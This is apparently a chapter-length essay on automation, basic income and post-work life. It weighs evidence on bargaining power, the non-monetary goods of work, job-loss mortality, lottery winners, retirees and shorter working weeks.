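Even a generous income may not be secure if its recipients have no way to defend it. Workers can bargain because employers lose something when they leave. Kasy and Lehner argue that an unconditional income strengthens workers' position, since someone who can afford to quit can more easily refuse low pay or bad treatment. According to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), many of the German recipients said this safety net improved their bargaining position.

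There is little evidence so far that the extra income got recipients better jobs. In the American trial, their wages and working conditions did not improve, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour. That may be because there were too few recipients to affect the labour market. Korinek and Juelfs show that if everyone had more outside income, fewer people would look for work and wages would rise. But wages would rise only while firms still wanted the workers. If software can do a clerk's job for $5,000 a year, the clerk can't get better pay by threatening to quit.

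*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI gradually takes over this work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever rebels. The problems also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that rely on those companies for taxes have less reason to resist.

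In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the effect of AI to the resource curse. Some governments that live on oil revenue invest little in their people, because the revenue doesn't depend on how educated their citizens are. Drago and Laine fear that AI could give the governments of rich countries the same reason to neglect their people. They want developers to build tools that keep people economically useful, and they want control of AI to be widely spread. For someone who wants a post-work society, this is a more serious objection than the complaint that a basic income would support people who choose to surf all day. It suggests that people could vote for automation and a basic income, and later lose the income because nobody needed their cooperation.

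People who did no paid work could still vote to protect their income. Most pensioners in rich countries do no paid work and so cannot strike, but governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions. In most years since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. A basic income paid to everyone would have even more voters behind it. Payments might also affect how many people vote. Salokangas and colleagues cite a study that found higher turnout among recipients in Finland, although the American trial found no effect on political participation.

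Pensioners are a reassuring but imperfect example, because they have working children who expect pensions of their own, and most people think pensioners earned their retirement. Kulveit and colleagues would also say that votes count partly because a government that ignored an election would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused orders. A government with automated offices, factories and weapons would have less to fear. How much this matters depends on how far automation goes, since a strike could still halt a country where most people work twenty hours a week.

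Law offers some protection, but an ordinary statute may not be enough. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend to about half of what the formula in state law would have paid, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. A constitutional right to the payment would have been harder to override. Norway has lived partly on oil and remained democratic, but it had strong courts, parties and unions before it found the oil. That is a reason to write income rights into law while workers still have the power to insist on them, and Korinek and Juelfs also advise building the institutions now.

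Owning shares may protect people more than a promise of benefits, since a government that wants to seize those shares has to break property laws that rich investors also rely on. Shares can also carry votes in companies. A single public fund is riskier because it would give whoever controlled the government a say in every large firm. Personal accounts, or several funds with independently elected trustees, would spread that power more widely.

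All these protections are weakest for people in other countries. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to American software has no vote in the United States and no claim on its tax revenue, and probably owns no shares in the company that made the software. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a truly universal basic income would include everyone in the world. Paying each person $100 a year would have cost about $790 billion when they wrote, roughly what the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. Korinek and Juelfs hope that companies and governments will share their gains through charity and development aid, but recipients can't enforce either.

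## What people lose when they lose work

A basic income can replace a clerk's wages, but not the clerk's colleagues or sense of purpose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, cites an American poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. If the respondents are right, a law that speeds up automation takes away something that money cannot replace, and even a very rich country has a reason to protect work.

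### Four goods besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog list four things people can get from a job besides pay.

| Good | What it means | A job that can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | Developing a skill and doing something well | A job far below the worker's abilities |
| Social contribution | Doing something useful for other people | Some finance jobs before the 2008 crash |
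| Community | Doing things together with people on fairly equal terms | A senior post in a very hierarchical firm |
| Recognition | Earning other people's respect | Honest insurance work, if the public distrusts insurers |

Gheaus and Herzog single out these goods because most people want them and money can't buy them. Someone who spends thirty years on a task that teaches nothing can't buy the skill they might have had. In principle people could find all four goods outside work, by joining an orchestra or running a food bank, but learning an instrument well takes thousands of hours, which a parent with a full-time job doesn't have. Most people therefore get these goods at work or go without. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that, as long as this is so, justice requires a fair distribution of good jobs as well as fair pay. A legislature that agreed would have to worry about machines that took over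 skilled, sociable work, even if the workers kept their income.

Social contribution is probably the hardest of the four to find in a hobby. *Good Work: The Importance of Caring About Making a Social Contribution* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving it too little weight, and argues that most people will want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. The philosopher Noonan (2019) goes further in *The problem with “post-work”*, arguing that people need to be needed and that work has value precisely because other people's needs demand it. A retired baker can still bake for pleasure, but if machines supply the town's bread, nobody depends on the baker for food.

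Noonan counts raising children and caring for people as labour, though, so someone without a job can still be needed. When a warehouse is automated, its clerks' children and sick parents still depend on them as much as before. The worry becomes much more serious if machines take over care as well, which is the future Noonan has in mind.

### The achievement gap

Danaher, who argues against work because of how labour markets treat people, also sees a drawback to losing it. He and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that automation makes it harder for people to achieve things. An achievement, roughly, is a valuable result that someone brings about through effort and skill rather than luck. A doctor who works out what is wrong with a patient has achieved something. If software makes the diagnosis and the doctor signs it off, the patient gets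 the same treatment, but the doctor can't take much credit.

How much people lose to automation depends on what they still do themselves. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) summarises the argument that fully automating a task almost certainly reduces the sense of achievement that goes with it, while the effect of partial automation depends on what the worker still contributes and how freely they can decide how to do it. A warehouse clerk who no longer types up shipments loses very little achievement, so this argument is a much stronger reason to protect a doctor's job than the clerk's.

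People can also achieve things in games. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still study the game for years and take pride in winning. But a good move benefits nobody outside the game, while a doctor's work helps patients recover. If a doctor loses her job, chess can therefore replace the chance to excel but not the chance to help others.

Jean-Philippe Deranty, another philosopher, defends work more generally in *Post-Work Society as an Oxymoron* (2022), arguing that people neither can nor should do away with it. Societies will always have needs that people must meet together, and people develop by working at difficult tasks and learning to cooperate with others who depend on the result. A nurse, for example, can't abandon a patient when the work gets difficult, as someone might abandon a hobby. On this view, bad jobs are a reason to reform work rather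 than abolish it. But Deranty means something broader than paid employment, so the argument shows that everyone should take part in necessary tasks better than it shows that anyone should spend forty hours a week on them.

*AI, automation and the lightening of work* (Spencer, 2024) describes the case that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make in *Power and Progress* (2023) for steering AI away from replacing people and towards making them more productive. They think jobs give people status and self-esteem that no redistribution can replace, and they call a basic income "defeatist" because it accepts a loss of work that better technology could avoid. Acemoglu has also argued that good jobs encourage people to take part in politics, and he finds little appeal in a society where a few enjoy the prestige of working and many stay at home. This is a good objection to leaving the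 remaining work to a few people, but a much weaker one to a society where everyone works fifteen hours a week.

### The unemployed of Marienthal

Around 1930 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld wanted to study how workers used their leisure. The Austrian socialist leader Otto Bauer told him this made no sense when so many people had no work, and suggested he study unemployment instead. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, including Marie Jahoda and Hans Zeisel, chose Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill had recently closed. When the researchers arrived in the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of the village's families had nobody in regular work.

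The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging for loans, and political clubs lost members. The researchers timed people walking down the main street and found that the men moved slowly and kept stopping. When they asked the men to write down what they had done that day, many could think of only a few things. The researchers called the men's leisure "a tragic gift". The women were just as poor, but their days were full because they still had households to run.

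Half a century later, Jahoda used this and other research to explain why unemployment hurts. People take a job for the pay, but it also has latent benefits: structured time, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. Employees get these without planning for them, because the job requires them to turn up at eight and deal with other people whether or not they feel like it. Someone without a job can arrange all of this, but has to do so every day, often while feeling low.

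Marienthal is also good evidence for a simpler explanation, poverty. Unemployment relief was meagre and ran out. Families the researchers judged "unbroken" had nearly twice as much money per head as those they judged "apathetic". The psychologist David Fryer argued that lost income causes most of the harm, because people who can't pay next month's rent can't plan or do much of what they want.

Chan and colleagues describe a study in which Peter Creed and Shirley Macintyre tested the two theories directly by surveying unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the best predictor of how well people felt. Status, structured time and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. This seems to support Fryer on the largest cause and Jahoda on some of the rest. However, Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, and depression may itself make both bills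 and unstructured time harder to cope with.

Chan and colleagues cite European surveys in which unemployed people saw friends and family about as much as employed people did, and some saw them more. The activities they gave up were mostly clubs and outings that cost money. So a good income might preserve much of a former worker's social life, though someone who liked particular colleagues would still miss their company.

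### Deaths after plant closures

Comparing employed people with unemployed people can be misleading, because people often lose their jobs due to poor health. Economists therefore study plant closures, in which healthy and unhealthy workers alike lose their jobs.

The best-known study of this kind, Browning and Heinesen's *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (2012), compared men in Denmark whose workplaces closed with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. Chan and colleagues report that mortality among the men whose workplaces closed was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. The 11% figure probably covers the whole twenty years, as the equivalent figure does in Browning and Heinesen's 2011 working paper of the same title. That paper found an increase of 84% in the first year and 10% over the twenty years.

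The working paper also expresses the percentages as numbers of deaths. Out of 10,000 men who lost their jobs, 137 would die within four years, compared with 101 if their plants had stayed open. Over twenty years, the figures are 1,167 and 1,056. The 36 extra deaths in the first four years include 12 from heart attacks and strokes, 5 from alcohol-related disease and 5 from suicide. Subtracting the first four years leaves 1,030 deaths compared with 955. Since the men's mortality was still about 8% higher in this later period, the plant closures did not simply hasten deaths that would have happened a year or two later.

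Other countries show a similar pattern. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rates were 50% to 100% higher in the following year and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that difference lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 12 to 18 months earlier. *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2024) followed 590,823 Finnish workers, 43% of them women, through a deep recession in the early 1990s. Those who lost jobs in closures or mass layoffs had death rates 17% higher up to 2000 and 9% higher up to 2020.

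These studies show that losing a job can kill people, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of living without one. Most of the Danish men found new jobs immediately, so some of the harm must come from the shock, worse jobs afterwards or lower pay. The men's earnings fell by 13% in the year of the closure and were still 8.5% lower ten years later. None of them could choose to leave work on a good income.

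Several findings suggest that money and stress matter a great deal. In Danish areas with unemployment above 9%, the men who lost their jobs died at two and a half times the rate of the comparison group in the first year. In other areas their death rate was 36% higher, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. Finding another job is harder where unemployment is high, so people there have more reason to worry about money. Chan and colleagues also cite research finding that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have better social insurance.

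The deaths of partners are even harder to explain by the loss of work's latent benefits. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020), which follows couples through official records, estimates 115 extra deaths over two decades for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, 40% of them among the men's partners. When a husband's factory closes, his wife keeps her own colleagues and daily routine but shares the loss of income, the worry and sometimes the bad habits. *Losing Heart?* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2012) found that losing a job in Norway damaged people's heart health, largely because they smoked more.

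If this is right, good unemployment insurance and plentiful jobs would prevent many of the deaths, but probably not all, since Denmark already had a generous welfare state. A law that speeds automation is therefore most worrying when it causes sudden dismissals. Letting a firm's workforce shrink as people retire would avoid most of this danger, though it would leave fewer openings for young people.

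### Work or cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra, describes an experiment in Bangladesh that measured the value of work apart from its pay. The researchers randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same weekly amount of money without work, or neither. Those who worked gained substantially more in psychological well-being than those who received only the money, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

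This is the best evidence that Fryer's explanation is incomplete, because both groups received the same amount of money. But the refugees lived in crowded camps, where the authorities barred them from most formal jobs and there was very little else to do. Work may be worth much more to them than to someone who can garden, sing in a choir and travel by bus. The experiment was also short, and some of the benefit may have come from novelty.

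Very poor people were willing to work for nothing, which shows that they valued the activity itself. This contradicts the view that work is only a burden, but it also weakens the case for protecting jobs, because the benefit need not come from a job. An unpaid role with the same routine and purpose might have done them as much good, provided they had something to live on.

### A job guarantee in the same village

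Marienthal is now part of Gramatneusiedl, the town where nearly every long-term unemployed resident accepted a guaranteed job. Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial so that half the first participants, chosen by lot, started in October 2020 and the other half four months later. They could then compare people who had started work with those still waiting.

The jobs restored much of what Jahoda thought the unemployed had lost. Participants reported more structured days, more social contact, higher status and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their finances also became more secure, but their physical health did not noticeably change. Unlike the refugee experiment, the trial can't separate the effects of work from those of money, because participants' incomes rose.

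People who knew they had a job coming also seem to have felt better and more included before they started, which a daily routine can't explain. Perhaps they were relieved about money, or perhaps knowing that the town had a place for them was enough. The trial strongly supports offering jobs to unemployed people who want them, but it compares those jobs with life on unemployment benefit, not with a comfortable life in a society where most people work little.

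### Good days and low ratings

Unemployed people may have days that are about as pleasant as everyone else's. For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), a German study, Andreas Knabe, Steffen Rätzel, Ronnie Schöb and Joachim Weimann asked people to record how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed felt worse than employed people when doing the same things, but they made up the difference by doing more enjoyable things while the others were at work. They still reported much lower satisfaction with their lives.

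For example, suppose a clerk rates eight hours of work at 5 out of 10 and eight hours at home at 7. An unemployed neighbour, a little sadder at home than the clerk, rates all sixteen waking hours at 6. Both average 6 for the day, but the neighbour may still think that life is going badly.

Someone who cares only about pleasant feelings could conclude that unemployment does little harm. An Aristotelian could not, because people can enjoy afternoons they consider wasted. But unemployed people who rate their lives poorly are not necessarily failing to flourish. They may be judging themselves by a standard their neighbours hold, such as the belief that every healthy adult should have a job.

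That standard seems to explain part of the gap. Chan and colleagues cite a German study of people who went from unemployment to retirement when they reached pension age. Their incomes and daily routines hardly changed, but they became clearly more satisfied with their lives once they were labelled "retired" instead of "unemployed". A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people in the same region, are out of work too.

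The British result seems to conflict with the Danish one, in which job loss was deadlier where unemployment was high, but both could be true. High unemployment may make people less ashamed of having no job while making it harder to find another, and the second effect matters more to someone with a mortgage. In a country that replaced lost wages, high unemployment might still reduce shame without making job loss deadlier.

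How people lose a job matters too. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* found in American data that laid-off men rated their lives lower than men who had kept their jobs, while the ratings of men whose plants had closed were not significantly different from those of men who had kept their jobs. Laid-off men tend to lose more pay and stay unemployed longer than men whose plants close. They may also take the dismissal more personally, since the firm chose to keep somebody else.

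### Do these goods have to come from jobs?

Defenders of a post-work society can accept almost all of this evidence and reply that jobs supply these goods because societies have organised everything else around jobs. If people spend most of their waking hours at work, their friends will be colleagues and their skills will be the ones the job needs. Gheaus and Herzog largely concede the point. They say there would be little reason, if any, to worry about how jobs distribute these goods if people worked much shorter and more flexible hours, and that a basic income would further weaken their case. They also suggest that the goods of work could be a reason to introduce a basic income if governments find it too hard to make jobs better.

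Mardosas (2024), in *Meaningful Work, Post-Work, and Contemporary Aristotelianism*, compares one of the firmest defences of work, by the philosopher Andrea Veltman, with the views of Srnicek and Williams. Veltman thinks there is only "a slim possibility" of living well without meaningful work, but also says that a few hours a day, or a few days a week, may be enough. Srnicek and Williams think people value work so highly for historical reasons, and that a different society could stop doing so. A large cut in working hours would satisfy Veltman and give Srnicek and Williams much of what they want.

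People could take a long time to stop judging one another by whether they have a job, and the change would be hardest in a country that had automated only some jobs. If a third of adults lost their work and the rest kept theirs, the workers would probably go on judging everyone by that standard. Shortening everyone's hours instead would avoid this, because no group would be left without work.

Many existing jobs also fail to provide the goods that defenders of work describe. A supervisor who gives orders all day can destroy any sense of community, and a job can leave people too tired to develop a skill in the evening. Gheaus and Herzog argue that the worst-paid jobs are often the worst in other ways too, because the people who do them have few alternatives. They are answering some economists who think pay makes up for a job's faults, since employers must offer more to fill a dull job than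 an interesting one. Protecting every job from automation would protect bad jobs too. Still, even a bad job may provide some of the goods. Gheaus and Herzog imagine people making cheap ornaments in a small workshop, with little skill or esteem but plenty of company.

### Wanting what is available

In *The Desire for Work as an Adaptive Preference* (2018), the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that people want to work partly because their societies offer them so few other ways to get what work provides. An adaptive preference is one that people form by adjusting to limited options. If he is right, the desire to work is weak evidence that work is good for people, and legislators, who usually take people at their word when they say they want to work, may be making a mistake.

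Spencer argues that someone who has no alternative to a sweatshop may come to prefer it and make the best of it, but that this doesn't mean their life is going well. Spencer concludes that economists should look at people's working conditions as well as their choices.

Cholbi's argument weakens the claim that surveys settle the matter, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Someone with no hope of finding a job might adapt by learning to like idleness, and that preference would be equally suspect. Adaptation also can't explain the extra deaths in Denmark, and it would be a bad reason for a government to overrule people. An official who tells a clerk that she only thinks her job matters to her should have something good to offer in its place. It would be fairer to ask people who have tried both work and a secure life without it, such as those who retired by choice.

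### Less work and better work

Spencer and Mardosas both look for a position between protecting jobs and abolishing them. Spencer wants automation to take over drudgery, shorten the working week and leave more people with interesting tasks, which a fairly small part of the workforce now keeps for itself. On this view, Acemoglu and Johnson are right that work can be good for people but wrong to focus on keeping them in full-time jobs, while Keynes made the opposite mistake by treating work as nothing but a burden. In *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, Spencer adds that even so-so automation can be worthwhile if it relieves people of dull work and gives them more time.

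To get this result, Spencer would give workers more power over technology. Works councils could give them a say over new machines, like the one German employees already have. Workers could also share in profits or own their firms outright. Worker-owners would have more reason than outside shareholders to buy software that made the job more pleasant, though Jauch's point about competition also applies to them.

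Mardosas gives the middle position an Aristotelian basis. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses the word "practice" for a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, which people pursue mainly for the goods found in the activity itself, as a good violinist plays mostly for the music. Farming, medicine, music and football can all be practices. Mardosas argues that people flourish by taking part in practices, whether or not anyone pays them. A surgeon can flourish at work and an amateur footballer can flourish through sport, but someone who repeats the same movement on an assembly line all day has to flourish outside work.

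This removes the need to decide whether work or leisure is better in general. It also supports both aims of the middle position, since making jobs more like practices helps people at work and shortening the working week helps them join practices elsewhere. Some useful work would remain tedious. Mardosas borrows Matthew Sinnicks's distinction between practices that mainly serve a community, such as care work, and those that let people use their abilities most fully, such as art, science and sport. Sinnicks wants everyone to have time for the second kind.

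The hardest case for the middle position is good work that a machine does better. Suppose a radiologist misses five tumours in every hundred and new software misses one. If the task were kept for the radiologist's sake, four more in every hundred patients with tumours would miss an early diagnosis. Acemoglu and Johnson point to evidence that radiologists and AI do better together than AI alone, and where that holds, radiologists can keep the work without harming patients. Otherwise, the patients' claim is surely stronger, and the radiologist will have to excel at something else. The case for keeping good work is better in jobs where human contact is part of what people want, such as teaching small children.

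### Why firms might automate the pleasant tasks

The middle position also depends on firms automating drudgery first, but they have no particular reason to, because workers' boredom doesn't add to their costs unless people start to leave. Spencer notes that cleaning jobs remain common despite decades of new technology, partly because cleaners' wages are low and their tasks are hard to automate.

Firms may have a reason to automate tasks *because* workers enjoy them, according to a model by the economist Joshua Gans in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026). In the model, a job combines several tasks that all have to go well, and workers like some of them enough to spend unpaid time on them. A firm that pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop people from spending longer on the ones they like. If the firm wants workers to spend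 less time on a pleasant task than they would choose to, it can automate the task. Gans calls this a containment motive, and it adds to the usual reasons for buying machines.

In the warehouse, a clerk who enjoys talking to drivers might linger at the loading bay. In the model, these unpaid minutes don't lower the firm's wage bill, though they seem to give it free labor. A firm that wanted shorter conversations could install a touchscreen, and the clerk would lose the best part of the day. Payroll records might not show the change, because two jobs with the same recorded pay and hours can differ in what people do and how long they actually work.

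In the model, the motive disappears if the firm pays a salary for a complete mix of tasks instead of paying for hours on each task. That would be a fairly cheap reform for some employers, though salaried staff in the United States often lose their right to overtime pay. Gans's model shows that the motive can exist, but it doesn't measure how often the motive affects what firms buy. Still, the possibility gives the clerks a reason to want a say in which software the firm introduces first, since they know better than its accountants which parts of the job they would miss.

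## How people fare when they leave work by choice

Most people in studies of job loss wanted to keep their jobs, but supporters of automation have in mind people who work less because they want to and can afford to. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues compare the unemployed with four groups closer to that description: lottery winners, retirees, people who live on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states with undemanding government jobs. They conclude that people can live well without ordinary employment, but that three conditions make a large difference. People need to be able to choose whether to leave work and how to live afterwards. They need activities that replace the latent benefits of a job. They also need a society that does not look down on people without jobs and that supports them when they are short of money.

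### Lottery winners

Few lottery winners stop working. Chan and colleagues report that in American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, even though the average prize in each study ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million in 2026 dollars. In the study with the largest prizes, those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

Many lottery winners take some time off. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports that fewer than 12% of surveyed Swedish winners quit their jobs, about 24% took unpaid full-time leave, 16% shortened their hours, and 62% did none of these. Winners of bigger prizes were more likely to take leave or shorten their hours.

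Official records give more exact figures. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared Swedes who had the same chance of winning in the same draw, so that only luck decided who won more. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, shortened the winner's working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%. Winners' earnings also fell, and stayed lower for more than ten years. Winners did not tend to change employer or occupation. Over a lifetime, someone who won at 20 would give up after-tax pay worth about 17% of the prize, and someone who won at 60 only about 4%, because they would soon retire anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Cesarini and colleagues (2015) put the average at 11%, the figure that Chan and colleagues use.

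Americans seem to take much more time off work when they win the lottery. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to compare 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 with people who won later. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less. They also paid 10 cents less in tax, so working less used up about 40 cents of the dollar and left them 60 cents more to spend.

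Part of the gap between 40% and 11% comes from different methods, since the Swedish figure covers a whole lifetime and leaves out the winner's spouse. A simpler comparison is the fall in a household's yearly earnings before tax, including the spouse's, for every $100 won, which was about $1.30 in Sweden and $2.30 in America. The remaining difference is large enough that Golosov and colleagues warn against applying one country's results to another. The American figure of 40% is also close to the earlier model of working hours, in which earnings fall by about 40 cents for each dollar of outside income when σ is 1.5.

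The average American prize was worth about $8,000 a year for life, within the range of many basic income proposals. If people responded to $12,000 a year in the same way, someone earning $34,500, the average for these winners, would earn about $6,000 less, which is like going from a 40-hour week to 33 hours. People on low incomes would probably cut back less. For each $100 won, households in the poorest quarter reduced their yearly earnings by $1.30 and those in the richest quarter by $3.10. This may help explain why the low-income Americans in OpenResearch's trial cut their hours so little.

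*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that people who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, mainly because they were happier about their finances. Their mental health and day-to-day happiness changed much less. Most winners keep working, so this is better evidence about wealth than about leisure.

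Lottery winners have the money and the choice that a post-work society would offer, but if they quit, most other people are still working. The same was true for people in the basic-income trials. Chan and colleagues take winners' reluctance to quit as a sign that work has value apart from pay, and they are probably right, but some winners may stay only because their friends are at work.

### Retirement

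Retirees are by far the largest group of people who live without work, and most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, even though their incomes have usually fallen and their health is getting worse. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that well-being hardly changed for about 70%. Another 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5%, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy circumstances, steadily improved. Wang found no group whose well-being fell permanently, but the data covered only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, which left out some of the sickest.

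Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to retire, for example because they were ill, lost a job or had a relative to look after. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired by choice, even after researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. This may be partly because people who are miserable in retirement are more likely to remember it as forced. But the pattern appears in several countries and fits the evidence on layoffs.

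Retirement seems to weaken people's memory and thinking. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages, and concluded that early retirement causes a significant decline. Later research in the United States and Britain supported this conclusion. Countries differ in other ways that affect memory, such as how long today's pensioners spent at school, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On average, people also feel slightly less purpose after retiring. But those who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom often feel more, so leaving work might benefit warehouse clerks even if it would harm surgeons.

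Social approval helps too, as it did for the unemployed Germans who reached pension age. Chan and colleagues also cite a wider European study in which depression fell by 23% once people passed the age for early retirement, even though neither their benefits nor their social lives had noticeably improved.

In some ways, retirees resemble the citizens of a post-work society more closely than lottery winners do. They have a secure income, few people blame them for not working, and many of their friends are free on the same days. But they have had forty years of work to acquire skills, friends, savings and the feeling that they have done their share. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would not have had those years, so studies of retirees cannot show how that person would fare.

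### Living on a partner's income

In a study that Chan and colleagues describe, a mother's well-being depended mainly on whether her situation, at home or in a job, matched her wishes. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worst, worse than mothers who had a job out of necessity and would rather have been at home. Mothers at home are a poor guide to a life of leisure, because most of them do a great deal of unpaid work. The study is better evidence that a law should let people choose their hours instead of assuming that everyone wants fewer.

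Leaving paid work is risky for people who then depend on someone else's money. Women with their own income are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a satisfying one. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, partly because many women gave up years of paid work for their children. A citizen who lived on a government payment would be similarly dependent, and could usually leave the government only by emigrating. This strengthens the case for paying people partly through shares that they own, and for keeping a way back into work open.

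### Light jobs in the Gulf

The oil states of the Persian Gulf have come closest to freeing all their citizens from hard work. In 2001 most of these states employed over 60% of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. According to Chan and colleagues, public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with life than private employees. Their jobs are more secure, better paid and less demanding. Many young citizens would rather wait for a government job than take a private one.

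The comparison cannot separate the effects of lighter work from those of better pay, and it covers only people with jobs. It is still evidence against the idea that people need long or hard work to be content. But much of the leisure depends on migrants, who do most of the private-sector work in several of these countries and have far fewer rights than citizens, so the arrangement is closer to Aristotle's Athens than to a society where machines do the work.

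The Gulf states also lend some support to Kulveit and Douglas's worry about people whose labour the state does not need. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded with more repression when citizens objected. But these governments were already authoritarian, so a democracy might have responded differently.

### How much work is enough

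If people need work to feel well, they may not need much. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a survey that followed people in Britain from 2009 to 2018 to compare each person's mental health when working and when not working. They measured mental health on a scale from 0 to 36, using twelve questions about sleep, concentration, anxiety and similar matters. The table gives the average gain over having no job. "Inactive" people were not looking for work, for instance because they were ill or caring for family.

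| Weekly hours of work | Unemployed men | Unemployed women | Inactive men | Inactive women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Over 16, up to 20 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Over 36, up to 40 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

For unemployed men, a job of up to eight hours a week brought about 60% of the mental health gain from a full-time job. For unemployed women it brought about 80%, and for inactive women all of it. Inactive men's mental health clearly improved only when they worked more than 32 hours, and their three gains at shorter hours could be due to chance. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that having a job at all is what matters, since the differences between short and long weeks are mostly too small to be sure of. That is a fair reading for women, but men's scores tend to rise with hours, and men employed for between 8 and 16 hours did significantly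 worse than those in full-time jobs.

Results for life satisfaction are less consistent. Men's life satisfaction rose with a job of eight hours a week or less, but women's clearly rose only with 20 to 24 hours. The British benefits system may have distorted some of these results, because people lost some benefits when they worked more than 16 hours a week.

Even so, the finding implies that machines could take over four-fifths of the work in the earlier example, a town where 100 people worked 4,000 hours a week between them, and still leave enough work for everyone, at eight hours each. A fifteen-hour week like the one Keynes expected would be nearly twice that. Kamerāde and colleagues therefore prefer sharing out paid work to giving an income to people without jobs.

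A one-day job may help people for reasons other than its eight hours of activity. It also gives them an answer to the question "what do you do?", which may help as much as the routine. The British furlough scheme of 2020 offers a test, because employees kept their jobs but at first could not do any work for their employer. The government paid them 80% of their wages while they stayed at home. Kamerāde, Balderson and colleagues (2020), in *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health*, report that furloughed people had about the same mental health as those still working full time, while people who had lost their jobs did worse.

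Furloughed workers lost their daily routine and the company of colleagues, but they kept most of their pay, a job to go back to and a respectable reason for being at home. This suggests that much of the benefit people attribute to work itself comes from income, security and status. Millions of people also stopped working at the same time, which makes furlough more like a post-work society than any lottery win is. But the researchers surveyed people in April and May, only weeks after the scheme began, and the lockdown was also hard on those still at work.

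For people with jobs, the quality of the work seems to matter more than the hours. Wang, Kamerāde and colleagues (2022), in *What matters more for employees' mental health*, found in a large European survey that meaningful work was related to mental health but hours hardly were. Shorter hours may still help. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of mostly European schemes, found that general and mental health tended to improve when employers shortened the week to 30 to 35 hours without cutting pay. Those schemes covered few occupations, but they gave whole groups of colleagues time off together.

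Unpaid activity can bring some of the same benefits. Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer for as little as one hour a week have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, with little further gain beyond two hours. The benefits are greater when people feel appreciated. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, however, so volunteering may help lonely older people less than these figures suggest.

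### What people do with more free time

When Americans lost working hours in the recession of 2008 and after, about half of the lost time went to leisure, chiefly sleep and television, and about 30% to work around the home, according to a study of time diaries by Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis. American men of working age who have left the labour force altogether are an even less encouraging example. They spend long hours in front of a screen, but many of them are ill. The economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half took pain medication every day, so their habits are weak evidence of how healthy workers would use an extra day off.

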